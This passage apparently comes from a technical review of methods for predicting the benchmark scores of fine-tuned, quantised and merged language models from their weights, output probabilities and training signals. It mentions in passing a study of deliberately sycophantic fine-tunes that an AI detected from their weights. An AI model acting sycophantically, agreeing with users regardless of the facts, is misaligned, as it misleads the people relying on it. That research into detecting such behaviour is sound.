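# Predicting the benchmark scores of modified language models from their weights and output probabilities

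## What is predicted, from which measurements, and how a forecast is scored

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. It computes these probabilities using a large set of stored numbers called weights. Some developers publish the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the model or alter it by training it further on new data, storing its weights in fewer bits, or blending it with another model. Each alteration produces a new model whose abilities nobody has yet measured. The usual way to measure them is with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. The score is normally the percentage of questions the model answers correctly.

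Several research groups have tried to forecast that score without running the benchmark. They use the altered weights, the probabilities that a model gives to ordinary text, or the first steps of the training that will produce the new model. Whoever alters a model can usually make a simpler forecast by looking up the score of the model they began with (the starting model) and guessing that the new one (the modified model) will score the same. A forecasting method is worth using only where it is more accurate than that guess.

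Many modified models are publicly available. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public repository, and drew family trees from the tags in which uploaders name a model's parent. The tree of Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, has 147 members across five generations. Eighteen descend directly from IBM's release, five by further training and thirteen by compression. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) puts the repository's growth at more than 100,000 models a month.

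### Fine-tuning, quantisation and merging

Fine-tuning is ordinary training that starts from trained weights instead of random ones. A program runs the model on a batch of new text, computes how badly the model predicted it, and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Many repetitions turn a weight matrix $W$ into $W + \Delta W$. Often the developer freezes $W$ and trains an adapter instead. The most common type, LoRA, stores the change as a product of two thin matrices, $\Delta W = BA$. If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096, $B$ has 16 columns, and $A$ has 16 rows, the adapter holds 131,072 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in $W$. Most generative models on Hugging Face now rely on adapters, according to *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*.

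Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits. Published weights typically take 16 bits each. A 4-bit format allows only 16 levels, so a program divides the weights into small blocks, picks a scale for each block and rounds each weight to a multiple of that scale. Suppose a block contains 0.70, 0.31 and −0.12 and the scale is 0.1. The file stores 7, 3 and −1 along with the scale, and the running model multiplies them by the scale to get 0.70, 0.30 and −0.10. The file shrinks to a little over a quarter of its size, and most weights carry a small rounding error.

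A merge combines several fine-tuned models, usually ones that share a starting model, by arithmetic on their weights. The simplest recipe averages the corresponding weights of the models. Other recipes add the changes from each fine-tuning to the starting weights, $W + \lambda_1 \Delta W_1 + \lambda_2 \Delta W_2$, with coefficients that the developer chooses. The simple recipes involve no training.

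Fine-tuning, quantization and merging pose different problems for a forecaster. Developers fine-tune a model for some purpose, which may raise its score on one benchmark and lower it on another. The rounding errors from quantization serve no purpose and mostly lower accuracy, often by very little. A merge has no training run of its own, so methods that depend on early training signals can't be used.

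### Why most modified models lack a full set of scores

Compressing or merging a model costs a developer far less than testing the result thoroughly. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) notes that the evaluations during a frontier model's development can cost thousands of dollars and take several days. A small model costs much less to test, but someone uploading another 4-bit copy of it still has little reason to pay for the tests.

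Few models have published evaluation results. *Cataloguing Hugging Face Models to Software Engineering Activities* (2025) examined 5,027 models meant for programming work and found evaluation results for 5.55% of them, often on different benchmarks. It also cites an earlier analysis of 63,000 models from across Hugging Face, in which 13.4% had accuracy details. Laufer and colleagues found that about a third of all models have no model card, the page that documents a model.

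### Three kinds of measurement

Some methods use only the weights of the original and modified models. They subtract one set of matrices from the other and compute, for instance, the relative size of the change, $\lVert W' - W \rVert / \lVert W \rVert$, where $W$ is an original matrix and $W'$ is its modified version. They don't run either model, so they can work on a machine too small to do so. The drawback is that weights affect answers only indirectly, so two changes of equal size can affect quite different abilities.

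Measuring output probabilities requires running the model on ordinary text, such as encyclopaedia articles, but doesn't require benchmark questions or an answer key. Every token of the text yields a measurement. To compare the modified model with its starting model, the forecaster has to run both on the same passages.

Early training signals are measurements from the fine-tuning run, such as how fast the error falls over the first steps or how large the adjustments to the weights are. Someone who downloads a finished model cannot use them unless whoever trained it shares the logs. But they are available before fine-tuning ends, when a forecast can still save the compute that the rest of the training would use.

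### Logits, perplexity and KL divergence

At each position in a text the model produces one raw score for every token in its vocabulary. These raw scores are the logits. The softmax function turns logits $z_1, \dots, z_V$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j}}$$

With a toy vocabulary of three tokens, logits of 1.95, 0.69 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10.

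Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a given text. For a text of $N$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_N$,

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \ln p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})\right)$$

The expression inside the exponential is the average loss per token. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one eighth would have a perplexity of 8. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Perplexity depends only on the probability the model gave to each correct token, not on how it divided the rest among the other tokens.

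KL divergence compares whole distributions. If $p_i$ are the starting model's probabilities at some position and $q_i$ the modified model's,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Suppose quantisation turns the 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 of the toy example into 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. Then

$$0.70 \ln\frac{0.70}{0.60} + 0.20 \ln\frac{0.20}{0.30} + 0.10 \ln\frac{0.10}{0.10} \approx 0.108 - 0.081 + 0 = 0.027$$

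The KL divergence is zero only when the two models agree on the probability of every token. Swapping the two models changes it from 0.027 to 0.029. Researchers usually average it over all positions in a text. Both models gave the third token a probability of 0.10, so if that token came next, the loss at that position, and therefore its contribution to perplexity, would be the same for both models, even though the KL divergence is 0.027.

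Neither quantity is a benchmark score. On a multiple-choice test, the evaluation software commonly picks the answer letter with the highest probability, so the answer changes only when a different letter becomes the most probable. For example, on a question with three options, the starting model might give probabilities of 0.42, 0.40 and 0.18, and the modified model 0.40, 0.42 and 0.18. The answer changes even though the KL divergence is about 0.001, some 27 times smaller than in the previous example, where the answer stayed the same. A question that one model gets right and the other gets wrong is called a flip, and studies of compressed models count flips alongside the overall score.

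### How noisy the target is

A benchmark contains a limited sample of the questions its authors could have written, and another sample would have given a somewhat different score. For a true accuracy $p$ and $n$ independent questions, the standard error of the score is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, has 1,319 test questions. At 70% accuracy, the standard error is 1.3 points, so the 95% interval is about ±2.5 points. The standard error is larger on smaller benchmarks. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calculates a standard error of 4 points at 50% accuracy on HumanEval, a programming benchmark of 164 problems.

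The comparison of a modified model with its starting model is more precise than this, because both answer the same questions and mostly agree on them. Only the flips contribute. If a share $b$ of all questions flips from right to wrong and a share $c$ from wrong to right, the score changes by $c - b$, with a standard error of

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{b + c - (b - c)^2}{n}}$$

If 6% of the 1,319 answers flip from right to wrong and 4% flip from wrong to right, the modified model scores 2 points lower. The standard error, calculated from the paired answers to each question, is about 0.9 points, so a real drop is fairly likely. Someone who treated the two scores as independent would get a standard error of 1.8 and could conclude almost nothing. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends the paired calculation whenever practical and calls the gain in precision "free".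 The standard error is also smaller when fewer answers flip. If 2% had flipped to wrong and none to right, the drop would still be 2 points, but the standard error would be only 0.4.

This noise limits how accurate any forecast can be. A forecaster who knew the true flip rates of 6% and 4%, but not which questions the benchmark contains, would still miss the measured change by about 0.7 points on average. A method with errors near that size on changes of one or two points has little room to improve.

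Many evaluations let the model draw its answer at random from its probabilities, so a second run can give a different score. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* distinguishes this prediction noise from data noise, which comes from using a limited set of questions. When it compared finished models on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the data noise was typically less than half as large as the prediction noise. Averaging over several answers per question reduces the prediction noise.

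A score also depends on the test set-up, which includes the wording of the prompt, the length allowed for an answer, and the rule for extracting the answer. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) found that three organisations reported MATH-500 scores for GPT-5 ranging from 84.7% to 98.9%, a far wider spread than sampling could produce. Of the 213 GPT-5 results it collected, 95% lacked the sampling temperature or the length limit. A forecaster who takes the starting model's score from a published table but runs the test on the modified model themselves may be predicting the effect of a different set-up rather than the effect of the modification.

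A benchmark can also be too hard to show differences between models. In *A Night at the LLM Zoo*, Biggs, Soro and colleagues (2026) built a collection of 300 small GPT-2-type models with 51 to 355 million parameters. At each of three sizes, they trained one model for 85% of the planned steps, copied it 100 times and finished the copies on 85 different mixtures of web text, books, mathematics, code and French. They scored 435 models on MMLU, a four-option exam across many academic subjects, using 2,000 questions. The models produced at most ten distinct accuracies, all within five questions of 24.2%, which is roughly what guessing yields. The log-probabilities, however, differed on all 2,000 questions. The models had a preferred answer letter, and no change in the probabilities was large enough to change it. Biggs and colleagues left MMLU out of their results for this reason. The no-change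 guess would have been nearly perfect on that benchmark, leaving little room for even a sensitive measurement to improve on it.

### The no-change forecast and the skill score

The no-change forecast is that a modified model will score exactly what its starting model scores. Meteorologists use the same method, called persistence, when they predict that tomorrow's weather will be like today's. This forecast is hard to beat when most changes are small.

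The skill score expresses how far a method beats it:

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{mean absolute error of the method}}{\text{mean absolute error of the no-change forecast}}$$

A perfect method has a skill of 1. A method only as accurate as the no-change forecast has a skill of 0, and a less accurate one has a negative skill. Suppose a starting model scores 70.0, its owner makes three modified models, and two methods, A and B, forecast the modified models' scores.

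| Modified model | Actual score | No-change forecast | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit quantisation | 68.5 | 70.0 | 69.0 | 65.5 |
| Fine-tune | 66.0 | 70.0 | 67.0 | 63.0 |
| Merge | 71.0 | 70.0 | 69.5 | 68.0 |
| Mean absolute error | | 2.17 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| Skill | | 0 | 0.54 | −0.38 |

Method B ranks the three models perfectly, and its forecasts have a correlation of exactly 1 with the actual scores, so it works for picking the best of the three. But every forecast is 3 points too low, and assuming no change would have predicted the scores themselves more accurately.

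$R^2$ is a skill score that uses the same formula on squared errors, with the average of the actual scores as its reference. That average is easy to beat when the modified models come from many different starting models, because it ignores what is already known about each starting model.

*Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (Tamura, Yano and colleagues, 2025) presents two methods that use a model's ancestry to predict its results. The first, Model Lineage Averaging, predicts a model's result on each question as the average result of its nearest relatives. If the only relative is the starting model, this is the no-change forecast applied to each question. The second, lineage-regularised matrix factorisation, describes every model and every question by a short list of numbers fitted to known results, and adds a penalty when related models receive very different lists. On up to 2,934 models from a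 public leaderboard, the penalty raised the correlation with actual performance by as much as 7 to 10 percentage points over methods that ignored ancestry. This is good evidence that modified models inherit most of their scores, but we can learn very little from a correlation across many models about how well anyone can predict the part they do not inherit.

An invented example shows why. Three starting models of very different sizes score 30, 55 and 80. Each has two modified models, one scoring 2 points more than its starting model and the other 2 points less. A method that predicts every change in the wrong direction, giving 32 where the score is 28 and 28 where it is 32, still reaches a correlation of 0.98 over the six models, because nearly all the variation is between the three sizes. Its average error is 4 points, against 2 for the no-change forecast, so its skill is −1. Published correlations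 from mixed collections of models may mislead in the same way whenever the measurement correlates with size or general quality. Tamura and colleagues observe that attributes such as parameter count are often identical or nearly so within one family, and they tested related and mixed collections separately.

### Forecasts that use no internal measurement

Some forecasting methods use neither the model's weights nor its output probabilities. Park, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, gave GPT-5 a written description of a task and its test conditions, with the dataset's name and all results removed, and asked it to predict the score. Over 1,523 results from 2025 papers, its predictions missed by 14.6 points on average. Always predicting the test set's average misses by 23.0, so the skill against that reference is about 0.37. All the scores belonged to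 GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so the exercise tested predictions of task difficulty. It can't separate a starting model from its quantised copy, because the task description is the same for both. Zeng and Papailiopoulos instead fill gaps in a table of known scores that covers 84 models and 133 benchmarks, with 23.3% of the cells occupied. Their method, BenchPress, gives each model and each benchmark a general level and adds two hidden factors for how models and benchmarks interact. When they hid half of each model's known scores, it recovered them with a median error of 4.6 points. That is accurate enough to place a new model roughly, but the error is larger than the changes quantisation often causes, and someone must first run a few benchmarks on the model. The table also has only one row per model by design, because near-duplicates would have made the task trivially easy, so the result doesn't show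 whether BenchPress can tell a modified model from its original.

### Random splits, splits by family and models that did not yet exist

Researchers train most methods on models with known scores and test them on models they held back. Which models they hold back can decide the result. Suppose a collection holds 100 fine-tunes of one starting model and 100 of another, and a random split divides them into training and test data. Nearly every test model then shares its starting model with dozens of training models, so a method can do well just by recognising the starting model and returning the usual score of its fine-tunes.

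Biggs and colleagues faced a clear case of this problem because some of their models came in sets of four that shared a training mixture. If they had withheld only one model from a set, predicting its score would have amounted to looking up the score of a near-copy, so they withheld all four together. A split by family applies the same principle to modified models by keeping all descendants of a starting model on the same side.

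Splitting by family requires knowing which models descend from which, and uploaders often leave this out. In the analysis of 63,000 models that *Cataloguing Hugging Face Models to Software Engineering Activities* cites, only 30.2% specified their base model. A merged model also has several parents, so it may connect two families. Splitting by family can also be stricter than necessary. A company that fine-tunes the same starting model every week needs forecasts for further fine-tunes of that model. A random split within that family is a fair test of those forecasts, provided they are compared with the no-change forecast.

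Another weakness is that authors can adjust a method until it works on the models at hand. Testing on later models guards against this. Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted the scores of 27 models, each from a table containing only models with earlier release dates. The median error was 9.20 points with one known score for the new model, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten. These pooled figures count each revealed score as having zero error, which makes the result for ten look better than it is. Although the training data stopped at each release date, all 27 sets of scores already existed when the method was designed.

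Park and colleagues came closer to real forecasting. They collected 79 results from 52 newly released papers and had GPT-5 predict them before outside search engines had indexed the papers. With web search, and excluding cases where the search found the target paper, GPT-5's average error was 14.1 points, compared with 25.5 for the test-set average. The experiments behind those papers had already been run. A registered forecast goes further because its author fixes and dates both the forecast and the scoring rule before the result exists or before anyone making the forecast has seen it.

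## Accuracy predicted from weights alone

Early work on predicting accuracy from weights alone studied image classifiers. In *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights*, Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues (2020) trained about 120,000 small networks and found that simple statistics of the weights could predict accuracy very closely. This result is hard to apply to fine-tunes of a single language model, which differ from one another far less than those networks did.

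### A predictor trained on 120,000 image networks

Every network had the same design, with three convolutional layers, which slide small filters across an image, followed by a final layer that chose one of ten classes, for a total of 4,970 weights. The four datasets were MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion MNIST (clothing), and greyscale versions of CIFAR10 (photographs of objects) and SVHN (house numbers). For each dataset, Unterthiner and colleagues trained 30,000 networks, each with a random combination of training settings, such as the learning rate, the type of optimiser and the share of the training data to use.

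They then reduced each network to 56 numbers. For each of the four layers, they computed the mean, variance, minimum, maximum and three quartiles of the weights and, separately, of the biases (constants that a layer adds to its outputs). Their predictor was a gradient boosting machine, a sum of many small decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. They trained it on half of the networks, 15,000 per dataset, and used the other half for a single final test.

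As a comparison, the same kind of predictor received only the seven training settings and no information about the weights:

| Dataset | $R^2$ from 56 weight statistics | $R^2$ from 7 training settings |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.993 | 0.918 |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.993 | 0.924 |
| CIFAR10, greyscale | 0.984 | 0.934 |
| SVHN, greyscale | 0.986 | 0.935 |

The right-hand column shows that knowing the training recipe is enough to predict most of the variation in accuracy. Compared with that forecast, the weight statistics cut the typical (root-mean-square) error by about half on CIFAR10 and SVHN and by about 70% on the other two datasets. This gain is real, but smaller than an $R^2$ of 0.98 suggests.

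Many of the networks had also learned nothing. On three of the four datasets, the most common accuracy was around 10%, the level expected from guessing among ten classes, while the best CIFAR10 network reached 56%. Among the CIFAR10 networks trained with the optimisers Adam and RMSProp, the largest bias in the final layer was below 0.1 in every near-chance network and above 0.1 in every other network. A predictor that only detects failed training runs will therefore explain much of the variance in such a collection.

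Fine-tunes of a competent model rarely fail so completely, and a predictor with the same typical error is much less useful when scores are close together. Suppose the accuracies in a varied collection have a standard deviation of 15 points. A predictor with an $R^2$ of 0.984 then has a typical error of 1.9 points. With errors of that size on fine-tunes whose scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, its $R^2$ would be about −0.6, and guessing the average score for every fine-tune would be more accurate.

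The 56 statistics also don't capture how weights are arranged within a layer. Randomly shuffling all the weights in one layer would almost certainly stop the network from working, but the layer's mean, variance and quartiles would not change, so the predicted accuracy would stay the same. The predictor works because ordinary training doesn't produce shuffled networks, and good and bad training runs lead to different distributions of weights. It cannot be used to test whether a network computes anything useful.

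Unterthiner and colleagues also applied each predictor, without any adjustment, to networks from the other three datasets. They measured how well it ranked the networks with Kendall's $\tau$, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Kendall's $\tau$ ranged from 0.60 to 0.80, compared with 0.85 to 0.93 on the predictor's own dataset. A $\tau$ of 0.60 means that about 80% of pairs are in the right order. The predicted accuracies were further from the true ones, partly because the datasets differ in difficulty. Most MNIST networks scored above 60%, but no CIFAR10 network did. The predictors could therefore help someone choose between networks for an unfamiliar dataset, but not forecast their scores.

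The test on unseen architectures used 216 ResNets, which are much larger image networks, in three widths. Only the final layer's statistics could transfer, because the other layers did not match. The $\tau$ between predicted and actual test accuracy was 0.28, 0.59 and 0.32 for the three widths. Ranking the networks by training accuracy gave 0.83, 0.77 and 0.64.

### Fitting a power law to a layer's singular values

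Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney developed a different measurement, which doesn't need to be trained on networks with known scores. It uses the singular values of a weight matrix. A matrix stretches its input by different amounts along different perpendicular directions, and the singular values $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots$ are those amounts. In a matrix of random numbers, they stay below a fairly sharp upper limit. During training, some singular values grow far beyond this limit, which gives their histogram a long tail. The theory holds that a well-trained layer has a heavy tail, with many values well above the typical one.

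Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2021), in *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks*, measured the tail as follows:

1. For each layer, compute the singular values and square them. The squares $\lambda_i = \sigma_i^2$ are the eigenvalues of $W^\top W$, up to a constant factor.
2. Choose a starting point $\lambda_{\min}$ for the tail and fit a power law, $\rho(\lambda) \propto \lambda^{-\alpha}$, to the values between $\lambda_{\min}$ and the largest value, $\lambda_{\max}$.
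3. Repeat the fit for other starting points and keep the one with the smallest gap between the fitted and actual cumulative distributions.
4. Average the exponents $\alpha$ over all layers.

With an exponent of 2, the density of values falls to a quarter each time $\lambda$ doubles. With an exponent of 4, it falls to a sixteenth. A smaller exponent therefore means a heavier tail and, according to the theory, a better model. For a tail with no upper limit, the standard estimate from $n$ values is

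$$\alpha = 1 + \frac{n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln(\lambda_i / \lambda_{\min})}$$

The values 1, 1.5, 2.2, 4 and 12 give an exponent of about 2.0. The more tightly packed values 1, 1.2, 1.4, 1.7 and 2 give about 3.9. Real fits use many more values and include the upper limit. The fit becomes unreliable when the exponent is above about 6, and Martin and colleagues treat such an exponent only as a sign of a poorly trained layer.

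Multiplying a whole matrix by a constant doesn't change its exponent. Martin and colleagues also used a weighted version that does take account of each layer's scale:

$$\hat{\alpha} = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{l=1}^{L} \alpha_l \log \lambda_{\max,l}$$

where $L$ is the number of layers.

### What the exponents ranked correctly

Martin and colleagues compared these measures with the published accuracies of image models. Among models with the same basic design, the weighted exponent ranked accuracy well. It put all five models in one ResNet series and all four in the DenseNet series in the correct order. In a larger series of 19 ResNets, its rank correlation with accuracy had a magnitude of 0.89.

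These series were easy to rank in other ways. Two simpler measures of the overall size of the weights also ordered the five ResNets and the four DenseNets perfectly, and reached 0.79 on the series of 19. In each of the main series, the shallowest model was the least accurate and the deepest the most accurate, so counting layers would have recovered much of the ranking. Martin and colleagues then extended the analysis to more than 400 models, but their summary covers only 108 of them. It leaves out architectures with fewer than five models and those in which the measure did not correlate with test error in the expected direction, so its averages can't show how often the method fails.

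The weighted exponent misranked two language models, OpenAI's original GPT and its successor GPT2-small. They have the same number of layers, but GPT2-small was trained on more and better text. The weighted exponent was 7.01 for GPT and 9.62 for GPT2-small, which makes the worse model look better. Martin and colleagues traced the error to layers in GPT with unusually small weights, which lower the $\log \lambda_{\max}$ terms. The plain average exponent ranked this pair correctly. However, it hardly distinguished the larger GPT2 models, with values of 3.82, 3.97 and 3.81 in order of increasing size, whereas the weighted exponent fell steadily. Someone comparing two new models of unknown quality would therefore have to choose between the two versions without knowing which one ranks the models correctly.

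One example compares a modified model with its starting model. A compression method followed by fine-tuning lowered the accuracy of a small ResNet from 91.45% to 91.02%. The plain average exponent rose, correctly indicating a slightly worse model, while the size of the weights wrongly indicated a better one. This is a single pair with a difference of 0.43 points, and the evidence within it is mixed because two layers of the better, original model had exponents far above 6, while the compressed model had no such layers.

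Pooling models of different depths can reverse the relationship between the average exponent and accuracy. *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest* (Martin and Mahoney, 2021) examined about 150 image models from a public competition in groups of equal depth. Within each group, the average exponent fell as accuracy rose, as the theory predicts. When the groups were pooled for one of the two tasks, the exponent rose with accuracy instead. The size of the largest singular values followed the expected trend only in the pooled data. This is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within every group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. The result is mildly encouraging for modified models, since all fine-tunes of one starting model have the same depth. But each competition model had gone through a complete training run with different settings, which can change the singular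 values much more than fine-tuning does.

### Later tests on language models

Yang, Theisen and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating natural language processing models with generalization metrics*, applied 28 measures to 360 translation models, which they trained with different amounts of data, sizes and settings, and to 51 published models from eight families. Measures of the tail's shape correlated with test error better than measures of the weights' size. Many older measures were designed to predict the gap between training and test error. These could predict the gap well and still rank the models wrongly by test error, because a model with a small gap can have high error on both. The results concern only rankings, and Yang and colleagues caution that no measure computed without data can track test error across all kinds of models.

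A more recent measure uses only the last layer. Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, derived it from a statistical model of training. In its simplest form it is a constant plus

$$\frac{1}{2} \ln \frac{\text{arithmetic mean of the } \lambda_i}{\text{geometric mean of the } \lambda_i}$$

and a lower value should mean a better model. The term is 0 when all the $\lambda_i$ are equal. For the values 4, 1 and 0.25 the arithmetic mean is 1.75 and the geometric mean is 1, so the term is 0.28.

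Wilson and colleagues tested the measure on two series of language models. On six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, its correlation with accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage was −0.66. On six Qwen3.5 models with 2 to 397 billion parameters, its correlation with accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, was −0.77. Both correlations have the expected sign, but neither is significant at the 5% level, which requires a rank correlation of about 0.89 in magnitude for six models. Accuracy also tends to rise with size in such series, so parameter count is a strong alternative predictor that requires no computation. The measure did not correlate with accuracy in vision transformers, or in image models that randomly switch off some inputs to the last layer during training.

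During the training of two Pythia models, the measure followed test loss much more closely, with correlations of 0.986 and 0.965. But Wilson and colleagues set one of its parameters using the checkpoint with the lowest test error, so the measure relied partly on the test results it was meant to predict.

None of these comparisons tests whether the exponent predicts the scores of fine-tunes of one language model better than the no-change forecast does. There is a mathematical reason to doubt that it would. An adapter with 16 columns in $B$ and 16 rows in $A$ adds a matrix of rank at most 16, meaning that it acts along at most 16 independent directions. Adding such a matrix changes the number of singular values above any threshold by at most 16. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 4,096 singular values, so their histogram barely changes. Even if the tail contains only 400 values, the exponent will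 usually change little. A forecast based on it would then be close to the no-change forecast but take more work to compute.

### Different factors, same adapter

It makes more sense to measure the change itself. An adapter file contains exactly that, as the factors $B$ and $A$, but the numbers in the file are not unique. For any invertible matrix $G$ of the right size,

$$(BG)(G^{-1}A) = B(GG^{-1})A = BA$$

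For example, take

$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 3 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad G = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The new factors are

$$BG = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \quad G^{-1}A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -3 & 0 \\ 0 & 3 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

and both pairs multiply out to the same change:

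$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 3 & 1 \\ 2 & 3 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The two adapters produce identical models with identical scores, but a predictor that takes the raw entries of $B$ and $A$ as input might forecast a different score for each. With 16 columns, $G$ has 256 entries that can vary almost freely, so the predictor would need a great many examples to learn that these differences don't affect the score.

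One remedy is to use only quantities that $G$ can't affect, such as the singular values of $\Delta W$. There is no need to multiply out the full matrix to find them. Their squares are the eigenvalues of the small matrix $(B^\top B)(AA^\top)$, which for 16 columns is just 16 by 16. In the example, the two pairs of factors give

$$\begin{pmatrix} 11 & 12 \\ 7 & 21 \end{pmatrix} \quad \text{and} \quad \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 12 \\ -15 & 33 \end{pmatrix}$$

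Both matrices have eigenvalues of about 26.4 and 5.6, so either one gives singular values of about 5.1 and 2.4 for the change.

Singular values measure how strongly an adapter acts but not in which directions, so an adapter that improves arithmetic and one that damages it could have the same singular values. To keep the directions, a program can first convert every adapter to a standard form. It writes $\Delta W = U \Sigma V^\top$, where $\Sigma$ holds the singular values and $U$ and $V$ hold the directions, and uses $U\sqrt{\Sigma}$ and $\sqrt{\Sigma}V^\top$ as the factors. If the singular values are all different, this form is unique except that the signs of matching directions in $U$ and $V$ can be flipped together. Alternatively, the predictor can be built from operations whose result does not depend on $G$.

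In *Learning on LoRAs* (2024), Putterman and colleagues designed predictors that respect this symmetry, aiming to predict accuracy on downstream tasks among other properties. The range of training settings matters here too, because a predictor can reach a high $R^2$ by detecting adapters ruined by a far too high learning rate, just as it could by detecting the image networks that never learned.

The change in a model's weights may also reveal what it was trained on, which could help a forecaster guess which benchmarks the training affects. *Extracting information from fine-tuned weights*, an account of ongoing research, describes evidence that fine-tuned weights carry information about the fine-tuning data. It also argues that the final weights may be predictable from a partly fine-tuned model, and reports that this was feasible in certain cases. A forecaster would still need a way to predict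 a score from the data or the final weights.

### Language models as readers of weights

In 2026 several researchers gave the weights of a network directly to a large language model and asked questions about them. Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026), in *WeightBench*, turned this into a benchmark of 42 tasks, on networks ranging from game controllers with about 2,000 weights to language models with 7 billion. In ten tasks, the large language model may only read the network's weights, not run it. For instance, it has to name the environment in which a controller was trained, or find the parts of a language model that continue repeated patterns. In one task, which resembles a forecaster's situation with a fine-tuned model, the large language model must use the difference between the weights before and after fine-tuning to work out which concept the new data taught.

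On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-6.1-sol averaged 0.93 on the reading tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.74, with one or two attempts per task. None of the five groups of tasks involves predicting a benchmark score. Results on tests such as MMLU are used only to penalize edits that damage a network's other abilities, and the evaluation software measures that damage after the edit.

Five other tasks require a kind of forecast, in which the language model must decide whether a requested edit could work within the permitted limits or would need knowledge that the network never acquired. The three Claude models scored between 0.49 and 0.50, about what guessing would score, and GPT-6.1-sol scored 0.26.

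*Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) used Claude Opus 5.5 to repeat a study that Takehi and colleagues had done with GPT-6 Astra. Kundu wrote down the grading rules for each experiment before starting it and included ten untrained networks as a check. Claude recognised all ten as untrained. It also named the right Atari game for three of four game-playing networks, in 14 of 20 attempts. When asked about training data, it tended to give the most common answer. It said "English" in all 15 runs on three small language models, though one was trained on Python code and another on Japanese in Latin script.

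The result closest to predicting a modified model's behaviour came from pairs of fine-tunes of Gemma 3 270M, a small language model from Google. One model in each pair was sycophantic, tending to agree with users regardless of the facts. Claude identified the sycophantic model from the weights in all six attempts, which would happen by chance one time in 64. GPT-6 Astra had failed in all four of its attempts. Choosing between two models is still much easier than predicting how many questions either will answer correctly.

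Kundu reports benchmark scores measured after a model's weights were edited. Using up to 50 test runs on batches of practice problems, Claude edited the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B and raised its MATH-500 score from 6.7% to 58.1%. Some of the edits, all to the output layer, changed how randomly the model chose words, and others changed how readily it wrote "Wait" or ended its reasoning. In the original study, GPT-6 Astra changed only 0.016% of the same model's weights and raised its score from 7.9% to 48.1%, largely by stopping it from repeating itself until it ran out of space. A forecaster who looked only at the size of that change would have expected almost no effect.

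In *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) tested whether the weights themselves helped GPT-6 Astra find a known relationship planted in simulated patient data. They trained small networks on the data to predict deaths. Given the weights as text and no tools, GPT-6 Astra found the relationship in all 12 runs on networks of 353 weights. On networks of 3,457 weights, it found one type of relationship in all three runs and another in only one of three. When it could run calculations, it succeeded in all 39 runs, on networks of up to 38,401 weights. These included runs in which it had no access to the weights and could only feed inputs to the network and record the predictions.

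## Accuracy lost to quantisation, predicted from output divergence

A quantised copy is meant to reproduce its starting model in fewer bits. Any difference between the two models' output probabilities is therefore an error, and a larger difference should mean a lower score. Researchers usually measure the difference as a KL divergence, and some convert it into an expected loss of accuracy. The conversion can work well for a model once someone has benchmarked one of its quantised copies, but it carries over badly to other models. Most copies with four or more bits per weight also lose so little accuracy that a forecast of no change is hard to beat.

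### From an average divergence to an expected loss

The procedure needs both models and some ordinary text, but no benchmark questions:

1. Run the starting model on the text and record its logits at every position.
2. Run the quantised model on exactly the same text. It has to read the original tokens and not its own output, because after one different word the two models would be continuing different texts.
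3. At every position, turn both sets of logits into probabilities and compute the KL divergence.
4. Average over all positions.
5. Multiply the average by a slope, the accuracy lost per unit of KL.

Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh (2026), in *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models*, obtain the slope from a single quantised copy with a known score. They express accuracy as recovery, the copy's score divided by the starting model's score, and assume a straight line:

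$$\text{recovery} \approx 1 - \alpha D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

A copy with a KL of zero must have a recovery of 1, so one more point fixes the line. If the benchmarked copy has a divergence of $D_{\text{cal}}$,

$$\alpha = \frac{1 - \text{recovery}_{\text{cal}}}{D_{\text{cal}}}$$

The line can also be used to find the KL limit for a target score. Someone who wants to keep at least 99% of the original score can accept any copy with a KL below $0.01/\alpha$.

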